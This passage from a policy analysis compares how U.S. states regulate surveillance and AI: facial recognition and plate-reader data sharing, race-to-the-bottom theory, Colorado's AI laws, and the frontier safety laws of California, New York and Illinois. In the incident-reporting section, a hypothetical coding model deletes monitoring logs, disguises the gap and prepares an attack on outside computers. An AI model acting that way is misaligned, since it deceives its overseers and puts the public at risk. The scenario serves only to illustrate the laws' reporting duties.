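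In May 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that police in Austin and San Francisco, which both had bans on facial recognition, had been asking other police departments to run searches for them. Austin officers had done so at least 13 times since 2020, and one detective thanked the police in nearby Leander for a match. San Francisco officers had asked at least five times, without getting a match. These counts include only requests that left a written trace. San Francisco's ordinance forbids using information from facial recognition as well as the technology itself, and a police spokesman acknowledged that the requests broke it. About half of the bans that DeGroff and Cahn reviewed in 2021 did not forbid police to use information from other agencies' searches.

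A larger case later emerged in New Orleans, involving a private nonprofit rather than a neighboring police force. The *Post* reported in May 2025 that the nonprofit, Project NOLA, had been running live facial recognition on more than 200 cameras in the city and sending alerts to officers' phones. When the council loosened its ban in 2022, it still limited police to searches for particular suspects in violent crimes, but that limit did little while a private group supplied the matches. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025.

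A ban on using results from other jurisdictions is easy to write but hard to enforce. Enforcement requires a record of each request an officer sends, and vendors' logs do not include requests made by emailing a photograph.

### Recorded in the next town

A town that wants no license plate readers has a problem beyond data sharing, because a neighboring town's cameras still record its residents, as in the two Newburghs. The neighboring town also decides how long to keep the records and who may search them.

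Canceling a camera contract can leave a town knowing less about outside searches. A police department with cameras gets a log of those searches, can change its settings and can threaten to leave the vendor. Once the cameras are gone, the town gets no log, although other agencies may be searching for its residents' cars in the next town's records every day. Ending a town's program also leaves private cameras in place. Yakima's police, for example, had access to cameras at 92 Lowe's hardware stores.

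The spillover can also help residents of a town without license plate readers. If a thief drives a stolen car out of town, the next town's cameras may find it. Residents then get some of the benefit without paying for cameras, but they gain no say over the rules for those cameras.

Earlier, the spillover term *k* seemed small for cameras because a neighbor's rule mattered only to visitors. A shared network makes *k* larger because a lax department can expose the records of every department that gives it access. The town's privacy therefore also depends on its partners' rules and habits.

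That risk grows quickly with the number of partners. Suppose each partner agency has a 1% chance per year of passing data to someone who should not have it, and that the agencies act independently. With *n* partners, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For the 75 agencies Mountain View had approved, that is about 53%. With another 250, it is about 96%. The 1% is invented, but California's attorney general was suing one approved partner, the El Cajon police, for allegedly sharing plate data with more than 100 agencies in other states. El Cajon had searched Mountain View's data about 7,000 times in a year, and Mountain View cut off its access only after a reporter asked.

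### What a new vendor changes

Denver left Flock in 2026 after critics warned that federal immigration authorities could reach the city's data. On March 31 its council voted 7 to 6 to approve a one-year, $150,000 contract with Axon, which already supplied the police's body cameras. Axon was to install 50 license-plate readers, fewer than half as many as Flock had, according to Denver7's *Denver City Council narrowly approves Axon contract to replace Flock cameras*.

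The new terms limit database access to Denver's own public safety staff, and city officials said Axon does not pool customers' data in a sharing network. This removes the easiest ways for outsiders to get the data. Axon must delete records after 21 days instead of 30 unless an investigation needs them. Flock, Denver's former vendor, has since cut its recommended period to seven days, a third of Denver's.

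Schneier (2026), in *Axon Is Another License Plate Surveillance Company*, doubted that switching from Flock to Axon makes a difference, and quoted a warning that Axon's cameras also collect details well beyond the plate number. This is a good objection to the idea that a new brand reduces what the police record, but it is weaker against Denver's switch, which reduced the number of cameras and limited who could search them. Most of the gain came from these terms, and a city could ask Flock for many of them.

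Several members of Denver's surveillance task force urged the council to vote no because the city had no law governing license plate readers. A one-year contract is a weak substitute for a law, since the next contract can drop any of its protections. Flock told Axios, in *Denver cuts ties with Flock* (2026), that it still served more than a hundred Colorado cities, so its cameras will keep recording Denver residents who leave the city.

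In Illinois, the problem involved more than one company. The secretary of state's office found that Flock had given Customs and Border Protection access to the state's cameras, and later found that police in the village of Forest Park had done the same through a Motorola system (Citizen Newspaper Group, *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*).

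### Contracts, state limits and a common minimum

Contract terms are the remedy a city can adopt on its own. Mountain View's police chief said its contract already required Flock to enforce the city's limits, which gave the city grounds to complain but did not prevent unauthorized access. Stronger terms would require the vendor to notify the city before any sharing setting changes, keep search logs for years and pay a penalty for unauthorized access. Cities should also settle who owns the data, which was the main point of dispute in Los Angeles.

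A police department can bind its vendor by contract, but it can mostly control the partners it shares data with only by cutting them off. A state law can bind every department in the state. California prohibits sending license plate data out of state, and Illinois forbids sharing it for investigations of immigration status or lawful abortions. The University of Washington study cited research suggesting that police regularly violate both laws, as well as Virginia's limits on plate readers.

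Illinois has an advantage in enforcement because its law lets the secretary of state audit the companies' data. After the audits found that Customs and Border Protection had access, the office ordered Flock to end it and had Motorola shut off Forest Park's sharing. Towns that each checked their own logs would probably not have discovered both the access and the sharing.

California's rule is easier to check than Illinois's because an auditor only needs to know where the searching agency is, not why it searched. But it also hinders legitimate investigations more, because police in Nevada lose direct access to records that might help them find a kidnapper. Neither state can control what a Texas sheriff or a federal agent does with records from elsewhere. *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that more than 2,300 police departments assist ICE, so a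 federal agent whose own account no longer works could ask many local officers for help.

Only a federal rule could cover all of them. Republican members of Congress filed at least two bills in July 2026 to restrict the readers. A national list of forbidden purposes would be hard to agree on, since Texas and Washington disagree about abortion. Minimum procedural rules would be easier to agree on, and could require a case number, a short retention period and prompt notice to the department whose records an outsider searches. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice would go further and require a judge's warrant for searches.

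Congress could also require later searches of a car's record to follow the law of the place where the car was recorded. Texas police would then have to follow Washington's limits when searching Prosser's records, but could still search Texas cameras under Texas law.

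## Do states compete by weakening AI rules?

Supporters of a common minimum often argue that without one, states will undercut each other. A state relaxes its rules to attract a company's jobs, its neighbor does the same to keep up, and both end up with weaker rules than either wanted. This *race to the bottom* is a separate problem from spillovers, because it can happen even when a lax rule harms nobody outside the state that adopts it. The two-town model does not include this race.

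### How a race would work

Suppose State A and State B each choose a strict or a lax rule for AI companies. The companies bring business worth 8 units in total, which all goes to the state with the laxer rule, or splits evenly if the rules are the same. A strict rule is worth 3 units to the residents of the state that has it.

| | State B is strict | State B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **State A is strict** | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 3, B gets 8 |
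| **State A is lax** | A gets 8, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

State A does better by being lax whatever State B does. It gets 8 instead of 7 if State B is strict, and 4 instead of 3 if State B is lax. State B faces the same choice, so both are lax and each gets 4, when both could have had 7 by being strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The two states could promise to stay strict, but each would gain by breaking the promise. Both would be better off if a higher government made them be strict.

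The result depends on the numbers. A state that weakens its rule gains half the business, worth 4, and loses protection worth 3. If residents valued the protection at 5, both states would stay strict. Both would also stay strict if companies could not move, or if companies chose locations for other reasons, such as skilled workers or cheap electricity, because each state would then keep its 4 units of business under either rule. States therefore race to weaken their rules only if companies can move and the rules affect where they go.

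States are also more likely to weaken their rules when people in other states bear the harm. Suppose a strict rule provides 5 units of benefit, but 3 of them go to people in other states. Legislators who count only their own residents compare the remaining 2 units with the 4 units of business they could win, so they choose the lax rule.

### Delaware, pollution and California's cars

An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and it pays that state for its charter. In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, famously accused Delaware, which relied on this income, of writing its company law to please managers at the expense of shareholders. He wanted Congress to set federal standards.

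Company law seems to meet every condition for a race to weaken rules. Reincorporating takes little more than paperwork, and most of a company's shareholders live outside the state that charters it. But the legal scholar Ralph Winter argued in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose state let managers cheat them, which gives managers a reason to avoid such a state. Later research also found that most companies that did not choose Delaware stayed incorporated in their home state, and few other states were seriously competing to attract them.

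In 1992 the legal scholar Richard Revesz attacked the theory in environmental law, where it was a leading argument for federal minimum standards. He restated the case in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (1997). If competition among sellers of ordinary goods is desirable, he asked, why is it harmful among states that in effect sell companies the right to locate there?

Revesz relied on a model by Oates and another economist, Robert Schwab, in which places compete for investment by setting taxes and pollution limits. Looser limits attract investment, which raises wages, but the added pollution harms residents. Each place stops relaxing its limit when the extra wages are worth no more to residents than the clean air they give up. If the pollution stays local, this is also the right balance for the whole country, so the competition does no damage.

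The payoff table leads to a different conclusion because it assumes a fixed amount of business that states can only take from each other. Revesz accepted that competition can produce bad standards in some cases. A state that collects more in taxes from companies than it spends on services for them has an extra reason to attract them, so it will set its pollution limits too loosely, while a state that subsidizes companies will set its limits too strictly. Because the error can go in either direction, Revesz saw no general case for federal minimums.

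He also pointed out that a minimum standard in one area can move the competition to another. If Congress set strict pollution rules for every state, a state that had relied on lax ones might cut its worker-safety rules to keep its factories. Congress could end the race completely only by taking over all state regulation and taxation.

Kirsten Engel, one of four legal scholars whose criticisms of this work Revesz later answered, had surveyed state officials. Many said that fear of losing industry influenced their environmental standards, although studies generally found that such standards had little effect on where companies located. A race to weaken standards may therefore start because legislators believe companies will leave, even if they would not.

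The political scientist David Vogel argued in his 1995 book *Trading Up* that competition can also make rules stricter. Carmakers that want to sell in California must meet its strict emission limits. Once they have paid to design cleaner cars, they lose little if other places adopt the same limits, and they may gain an advantage over rivals that have not designed such cars. Vogel called this the *California effect*. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a collection of essays that grew out of Vogel's book, reported that virtually all scholars who had studied the question disputed the popular belief that global competition produces a race to the bottom.

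A market's upward pull on rules elsewhere depends on its size and on what its government demands. Greenhill and co-authors studied workers' right to organize and bargain collectively, and found that a country's protection of these rights depended less on how much it traded than on how well its trading partners protected them. A large market with weak rules would presumably exert no upward pull.

### Self-driving cars in Arizona and California

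In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, with an employee behind the wheel. California required a permit to test such cars. The permit cost only $150, but holders had to report crashes and occasions when a person had to take over. Uber argued that its cars were not legally autonomous because someone was always monitoring them. After a week the state revoked the registrations of all 16 cars.

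The next day Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, which required no special permit. Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads" and criticized California's bureaucracy. This is a clear example of a governor using lax rules to attract a company that could easily move.

On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The employee in the car had been watching a show on a phone. The board mainly blamed the employee's inattention, but it also criticized Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's lack of oversight.

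Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash that killed Herzberg, and in May Uber closed its Arizona program and laid off about 300 people. Most of the harm from Arizona's permissive rule had fallen on Arizona, so the governor had a reason to act at once. Oates and Schwab's model assumes this kind of feedback.

California also loosened its rules in this period. In late February 2018 its regulators approved rules allowing cars with no one inside, and Ducey signed an order on driverless cars a few days later. The regulators may have feared losing the industry to Arizona, but they had been working on the rules for years, and better technology would also explain the timing.

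The two states still regulate in different ways. Arizona put its approach into law in 2021. Before running cars without a driver, a company must certify that the cars can obey traffic laws and stop safely if the system fails. It must also give the police a plan for dealing with the cars. The state does not review the technology first, although the safety board had recommended that experts assess companies' plans before the state allowed tests. California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and offering cars to the public, and another state agency must approve paid rides. Companies also need $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee. A 2024 law lets the police report a driverless car's traffic violations to its manufacturer from July 2026.

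California's strict rules delayed driverless taxis but did not drive the industry away for good. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, three years before California let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. But by late 2025 it had more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area than in Phoenix. Californians went without three years of rides, though the delay may have prevented some crashes.

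California's power to withhold permits also affected people outside the state. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a San Francisco pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Regulators suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere, including in Phoenix. Arizona residents got a safety pause their state had not ordered, although Cruise may also have been protecting its reputation.

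### Colorado's two AI laws

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on how private companies use AI in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. Two years later, before the law took effect, the state replaced it with a weaker one. Of the three cases, Colorado's looks most like a state lowering its standards to keep business.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage a group because of a trait such as race, age or disability. The duty applied to both developers, who make or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, who use them. Its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops that duty and focuses on making sure people are told when automated technology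 has influenced a decision about them.

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped; general discrimination law still applies |
| Run a risk management program | Deployers | Dropped |
| Assess the system's impact | Deployers, at least once a year | Dropped |
| Report discrimination risks to the attorney general | Developers, within 90 days of learning of a problem | Dropped |
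| Document the system for its users | Uses, data, limits and tests for discrimination | Uses, data, limits and instructions |
| Tell people before the decision | Yes | Yes; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explain an unfavorable decision | The main reasons and the system's part in them | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Offer human review of it | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |

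Both laws leave enforcement to the attorney general. Until 2030, the new one usually gives a company 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue. For the first year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, enough to fund two-fifths of one position.

The headline of PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change more favorably, and some parts of the new law do go further than the old one. It protects anyone whom a company evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado, not just residents. It also voids contracts in which a developer or deployer makes someone else pay for its own discrimination. But the state did retreat on preventing discrimination, because the law no longer requires anyone to look for bias before a company uses the technology on someone, which is when its main duties begin. A rejected job applicant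 will learn that software influenced the decision but not whether it treats older applicants worse.

### Why Colorado changed its law

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, The National Law Review reported. Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 regular session, and in a special session that August, legislators agreed only to delay its start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

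On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) lists xAI's four claims, which are that the law compelled speech, burdened commerce between states, was too vague and denied companies equal protection. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, arguing only that the law was discriminatory, because companies would have to adjust their systems to avoid unequal results between groups and because the law exempted systems meant to increase diversity. The department did not mention the law's effects on other states in its complaint, although the White House often complains about patchwork rules.

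Three days later a magistrate judge stayed enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Legislators introduced the replacement bill on May 1, and both chambers had passed it by May 9, as FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14.

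The lawsuit probably affected the timing more than the content. In March, before xAI sued, Polis had published a framework that would have removed the bias audits and detailed mitigation plans and relied on notices instead. Legislators were also under pressure from the June 30 start date and the end of the session in mid-May. State Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of both laws, told Bloomberg Law that leaving complex subjects until the end of a session was "par for the course" in Colorado. The suit may still have made it harder to defend the duty to prevent discrimination, which was its main target. EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the changes, noted in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new law removed many of the provisions at issue.

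Industry lobbying fits the evidence better than competition between states. Technology companies had called for changes since 2024, and the governor agreed with them. The governor's office said that both consumer advocates and industry broadly supported the March proposal, so legislators were not simply giving in to companies. The two laws shared some sponsors, and few legislators of either party voted against the second.

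Competition between states may have helped make the lobbying persuasive. Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser warned that separate state rules made it harder to build "a strong technology sector". When the Senate passed the bill, Senate President James Coleman promised "a vibrant business environment", according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). In these remarks, the officials showed concern about business but did not name any company that was leaving or any state that was luring it away.

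The law also gives companies little reason to leave. Like its predecessor, it covers anyone "doing business in Colorado", so a lender that moved its headquarters to Texas would have to follow the same rules for its Colorado customers. The law even favors health-care providers that stay, because it exempts them from most of its rules only if they operate from a location in Colorado. An online clinic in another state therefore has more duties than its local competitors.

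Polis's position does not fit the theory well either. A governor caught in a prisoner's dilemma should want a common strict rule, because the state could then keep its protections without losing business to laxer states. Polis instead supported the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Weiser joined 39 other attorneys general in opposing it. Polis seems to have thought Colorado's rule was bad for the state, whatever other states did.

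California's rules are further evidence against a race, because California was tightening them while Colorado, a much smaller state, weakened its law. Both states' rules cover automated decisions about people and start on January 1, 2027. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's rules cover fewer companies, leaving out many smaller ones, and apply only to systems that replace human judgment. But where they apply, people generally have a right to opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it.

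The argument in Colorado is now about details. Crenshaw's (2026) *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce in October 2026, asked Attorney General Weiser to give companies at least 12 months after publishing the final rules. The Chamber found his office's offer to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations" too vague to plan around. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules. Weiser's offer may not last long, because voters elected Jena Griswold to succeed him in November, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*. The court's stay also covers the new law, according to LawFuel, so the state may be unable to enforce it when it takes effect.

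### Bans on rent-setting software

Many large landlords use software that recommends what rent to charge. The leading product comes from RealPage, a Texas company. In October 2022 the news organization ProPublica reported that RealPage's software drew on private data from competing landlords, which might let them keep rents high without talking to each other. Tenants sued, and in August 2024, after cities had already begun to act, the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage under antitrust law.

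| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | San Francisco's supervisors approve the first city ban |
| October 2024 | Philadelphia's council passes a ban |
| March 2025 | Minneapolis and Berkeley pass bans |
| April 2025 | RealPage sues Berkeley, which puts its ban on hold |
| May 2025 | Governor Polis vetoes a statewide ban in Colorado |
| October 2025 | New York becomes the first state with a ban; California restricts shared pricing algorithms in all industries |
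| November 2025 | RealPage sues New York, then agrees to settle with the Justice Department |

Bans on rent-setting software spread from city to city and then to states. In a race to the bottom, places would instead have dropped their bans to keep landlords, but the conditions for a race were missing. A landlord cannot move an apartment building to a laxer city, and a ban on one kind of software is unlikely to decide where anyone builds the next building. RealPage could not escape the bans by moving either, because they apply wherever the apartments are. The tenants who would pay the higher rents live in the place that makes the rule and can vote there.

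Opponents had to rely on courts and governors instead. RealPage argued that the Berkeley and New York laws violated its free speech rights by banning lawful advice, including advice based on public information. A small city may find it hard to afford to defend such a suit, even if it would win. In Colorado, Governor Polis feared that the ban would also stop useful applications of the software, such as identifying vacant apartments.

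The Justice Department's proposed settlement limited RealPage nationwide. The company could no longer use competitors' private data to recommend rents, and any private data used to train its models had to be at least 12 months old. It admitted no wrongdoing. Landlords had separately agreed to pay tenants more than $140 million. The settlement works much like a minimum standard, because it protects renters in cities that passed no ban and doesn't prevent New York from going further.

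### Rules that a company can escape by moving

Most state laws on AI use apply when the job applicant, borrower or tenant is in the state, so a company can avoid them only by turning those people away. A threat to do this is more credible in a small market. After Colorado began requiring salaries in job advertisements in 2021, some companies excluded Coloradans from remote jobs rather than comply. That became less practical as larger states, including California and New York, passed similar laws. Colorado, with about 6 million people, therefore has more reason to worry about going first than California, with nearly 40 million. This may be the best-founded part of the fears that Colorado officials expressed.

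Rules on testing and building apply where a company does the work. Uber could test its cars on any public road, and data center developers can often choose among several states. The theory's conditions hold much better here, although the competition is more visible in taxes than in safety rules. More than 30 states offer tax breaks for data centers, and a common safety standard would not stop them from competing this way, as Revesz predicted. People who live near a data center bear much of the burden of its noise and water use, so they have reason to push back, as voters did in November's ballot measures.

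A rule on training dangerous models could meet every condition. Developers can rent computing power in another state, a demanding rule could delay a valuable product, and an accident would mostly harm people in other states. If a state regulated only the training done within its borders, developers could train elsewhere and still sell the model to its residents. The California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers instead define the companies they cover mainly by computing power and revenue, so a developer gains little by moving a training run.

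## Do differing state laws fragment safety requirements?

From January 2027, large AI developers will have to obey frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois at once. Law firms advising these companies describe the result in opposite ways. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as one "core regulatory template", while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see them as part of "an emerging patchwork".

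### The three laws line by line

The statutes are California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
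| Developers with the main duties | Over $500 million in revenue the year before | Same; university research is exempt | Same as California |
| Safety framework | Ten topics, reviewed yearly | Same ten topics, "in detail" | Same ten topics, from 2028 |
| Report when releasing a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable risk summaries |
| Incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
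| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in this act | Yes |
| Ownership statement and fees | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, except as noted |

All three laws deal with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

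Each law centers on a safety framework that the developer must publish and follow. The framework explains how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. But none of the three states sets a level of risk that a model may not exceed. Each company chooses its own safety standard, and the states can punish it for not following that standard. Because the laws set no safety standards themselves, they can't subject a model to conflicting ones.

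Illinois goes furthest in checking whether companies keep their promises. Starting in 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither firm may have a financial interest in the other, the payment may not depend on the result, and the auditor gets the unredacted documents. The developer has 30 days to publish the report, with sensitive parts removed. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with its own framework and the law's other publication rules, so a company that follows a weak framework could still pass.

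California and Illinois protect employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers in both states must set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois also amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation in good faith. New York's act has no whistleblower section. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, California's law gives outside companies that evaluate models no protection from retaliation.

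The fines are small for large developers. One that reported an incident to none of the three states would be fined at most $3 million in total for a first violation, which is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Fines for a continuing violation may be higher, because the laws do not clearly cap them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but the fines apply only to large ones.

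### One incident, three states

Suppose a large developer uses a new model internally to write code. On Monday, March 1, 2027, its engineers notice that some monitoring logs are missing. By 9 a.m. on Wednesday they have good evidence that the model deleted the logs and disguised the gap, that nobody was testing it for such behavior, and that it was preparing a potentially catastrophic attack on outside computers. Nobody has been hurt.

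All three states use the same list to define a "critical safety incident." Most incidents on the list involve actual harm, but it also includes a model deceiving its developer outside of testing to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

| State | Who must receive the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Saturday, March 6, 9 a.m. |
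| Illinois | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | Saturday, March 6, 9 a.m. |
| California | The Office of Emergency Services | Thursday, March 18 |

The New York and Illinois deadlines start running when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. California's starts running when the company "discovers" the incident, a term the law does not define. If a court decided that discovery came on Monday, the California report would be due on March 16.

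The states require nearly the same contents in a report. Each state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. One page of text could serve all three states, but the company would still have to send it to four offices. The California Department of Technology directs developers to send California's copy to the Cybersecurity Integration Center, which the Office of Emergency Services runs.

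If the engineers found that the model posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency. All three laws word this duty almost identically and none specifies which authority, so one call to the FBI might satisfy them all.

If the company changed its framework after the emergency, it would have 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change, and one posting on its own website would be enough. It would also have to cover the new risk in its regular summaries of the dangers of internal use, normally due every three months, and send each state a copy. The public might learn nothing about the incident for a long time, because all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws.

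### Would meeting the strictest rule be enough?

A developer that meets the strictest version of each duty will meet the substance of all three laws. A report filed within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline, and a framework detailed enough for New York is also detailed enough for California. All three laws let a developer amend a report that turns out to be incomplete, so the faster deadline does not force it to choose between speed and accuracy.

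However, no single state is strictest on everything. Illinois comes closest, but a company that followed only its law would have no framework in 2027, when California and New York both require one. New York and Illinois also both require a statement of who owns the company, which lasts two years in New York and one in Illinois.

Even if the state laws were identical, developers would have to report to each state separately, because no state accepts a report made to another. Each law allows only a federal rule as a substitute, and state officials must first designate that rule as at least roughly equivalent. In California and New York, the substitution applies to incident reporting, and New York still requires a copy of the report. Illinois would let a federal rule replace its whole act, but only if that rule also required independent audits.

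States could recognize one another's rules. Another Illinois bill, *SB3444* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced, took a step in this direction. It would have limited developers' liability for critical harms if they published safety plans, and developers could have met that condition by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements.

### Why the laws resemble each other

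Much of the text is the same because legislators copied it. All three laws include the unusual provision that a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. New York's drafters also seem to have copied a cross-reference without updating it. In California's law, the transparency section contains the duty to send summaries of internal risks, and a later clause that keeps those summaries secret refers to that section. New York moved the duty to another section, but its secrecy clause still refers to the transparency section.

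Governor Gavin Newsom presented California's law as a blueprint for other states when he signed it in September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An analysis by the California Legislature names three advocacy groups behind the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. According to the Daily Herald, Illinois legislators later amended their own bill to meet concerns from the Secure AI Project, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor and how companies could protect confidential information.

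As first passed, New York's law applied to models that had cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it placed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity", and the amendments brought it into line with California's. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline and gave its new office the power to write rules. The alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) called some of the remaining provisions "a marked departure" from California's.

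So far, state legislators have voluntarily done much of what supporters of a uniform standard want Congress to impose. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, found the three laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audit requirement. Two of the states also require uniformity within their borders. California overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago cannot write its own rules.

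Nothing keeps the laws alike, though. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, beginning by January 2027. It must consider international standards and federal law, and match federal definitions where that fits the law's purposes, but it need not consider what New York or Illinois does. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation. Illinois's emergency agency will recommend changes in its annual reports, the first due by January 2029. If California raised its computing threshold and New York did not, a developer could be subject to New York's law but not California's.

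### How many AI bills become law

The most common evidence for a patchwork is the number of state bills, which depends heavily on what is counted. The 2025 figures mentioned earlier, 1,208 bills and 145 laws, cover almost anything to do with AI, including bills that would regulate only a state's own agencies. For the same year, the Future of Privacy Forum counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or deploy AI. It found about 210, of which about 20 passed.

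Companies pay lawyers to read bills that fail and lobbyists to oppose or amend them, but they do not have to comply with those bills. The three frontier laws do not regulate most businesses, so a hospital or small employer that uses AI has more reason to worry about laws on hiring, insurance or health care, where legislators have copied each other less closely.

### Where the cost estimates come from

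Advocates of a national AI rule often borrow their cost figures from the debate over privacy law. The best-known figure comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies. Its 2022 report, *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, estimated that if all 50 states passed their own privacy laws, those laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years.

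That estimate assumes that every state passes a general privacy law, though most states had none at the time. It also includes much more than the cost of reconciling different rules. In 2019, the foundation had estimated that a single strict federal privacy law would cost about $122 billion a year, mostly because companies would have less data to work with and would sell less effective advertising. A large part of what the foundation calls the cost of a patchwork is therefore the cost of protecting privacy, which an equally strict national law would also impose. The calculation leaves out the benefits to consumers.

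In 2019 California's attorney general commissioned Berkeley Economic Advising and Research, a consulting firm, to assess the state's new privacy act. The firm estimated the initial cost of compliance at about $55 billion, or 1.8% of the state's economy. This total depends on the cost it assumed for each business, which ranged from $50,000 for those with fewer than 20 employees to $2 million for those with more than 500. The estimate also covers only one state's law. Multiplying it by 50 would overstate the cost of similar laws in every state, because a company that has already mapped its data for California can reuse that work for Virginia.

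For frontier developers, the total depends mainly on how much each additional law costs. If the first state's law costs a company *F* a year and every further one adds *m*, then *n* laws cost

F + (n − 1)·m

Suppose a developer spends $5 million a year on its framework, risk assessments and reports, and each extra state adds $200,000 for lawyers, filings and fees. Complying in three states then costs $5.4 million, and complying in all 50 costs $14.8 million. If each extra state also required its own audit, raising the added cost to $1 million, 50 states would cost $54 million, more than a tenth of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold. The dollar amounts are invented, but they show why it matters whether states copy one another's laws. The added cost per state stays low when states share definitions and accept the same audit; otherwise, many individually modest laws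 become expensive together.

### Duties that differ and duties that contradict

Two laws contradict each other when a company cannot obey one without breaking the other. Contradictions are much rarer than differences, and there are none among the three frontier laws, each of which states that its duties add to those under other laws instead of replacing them. The closest problem is a possible conflict with federal contracts. California's law, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. New York and Illinois make no such exception, so a federal contract that required secrecy about an incident could conflict with their laws, though federal law might then override them.

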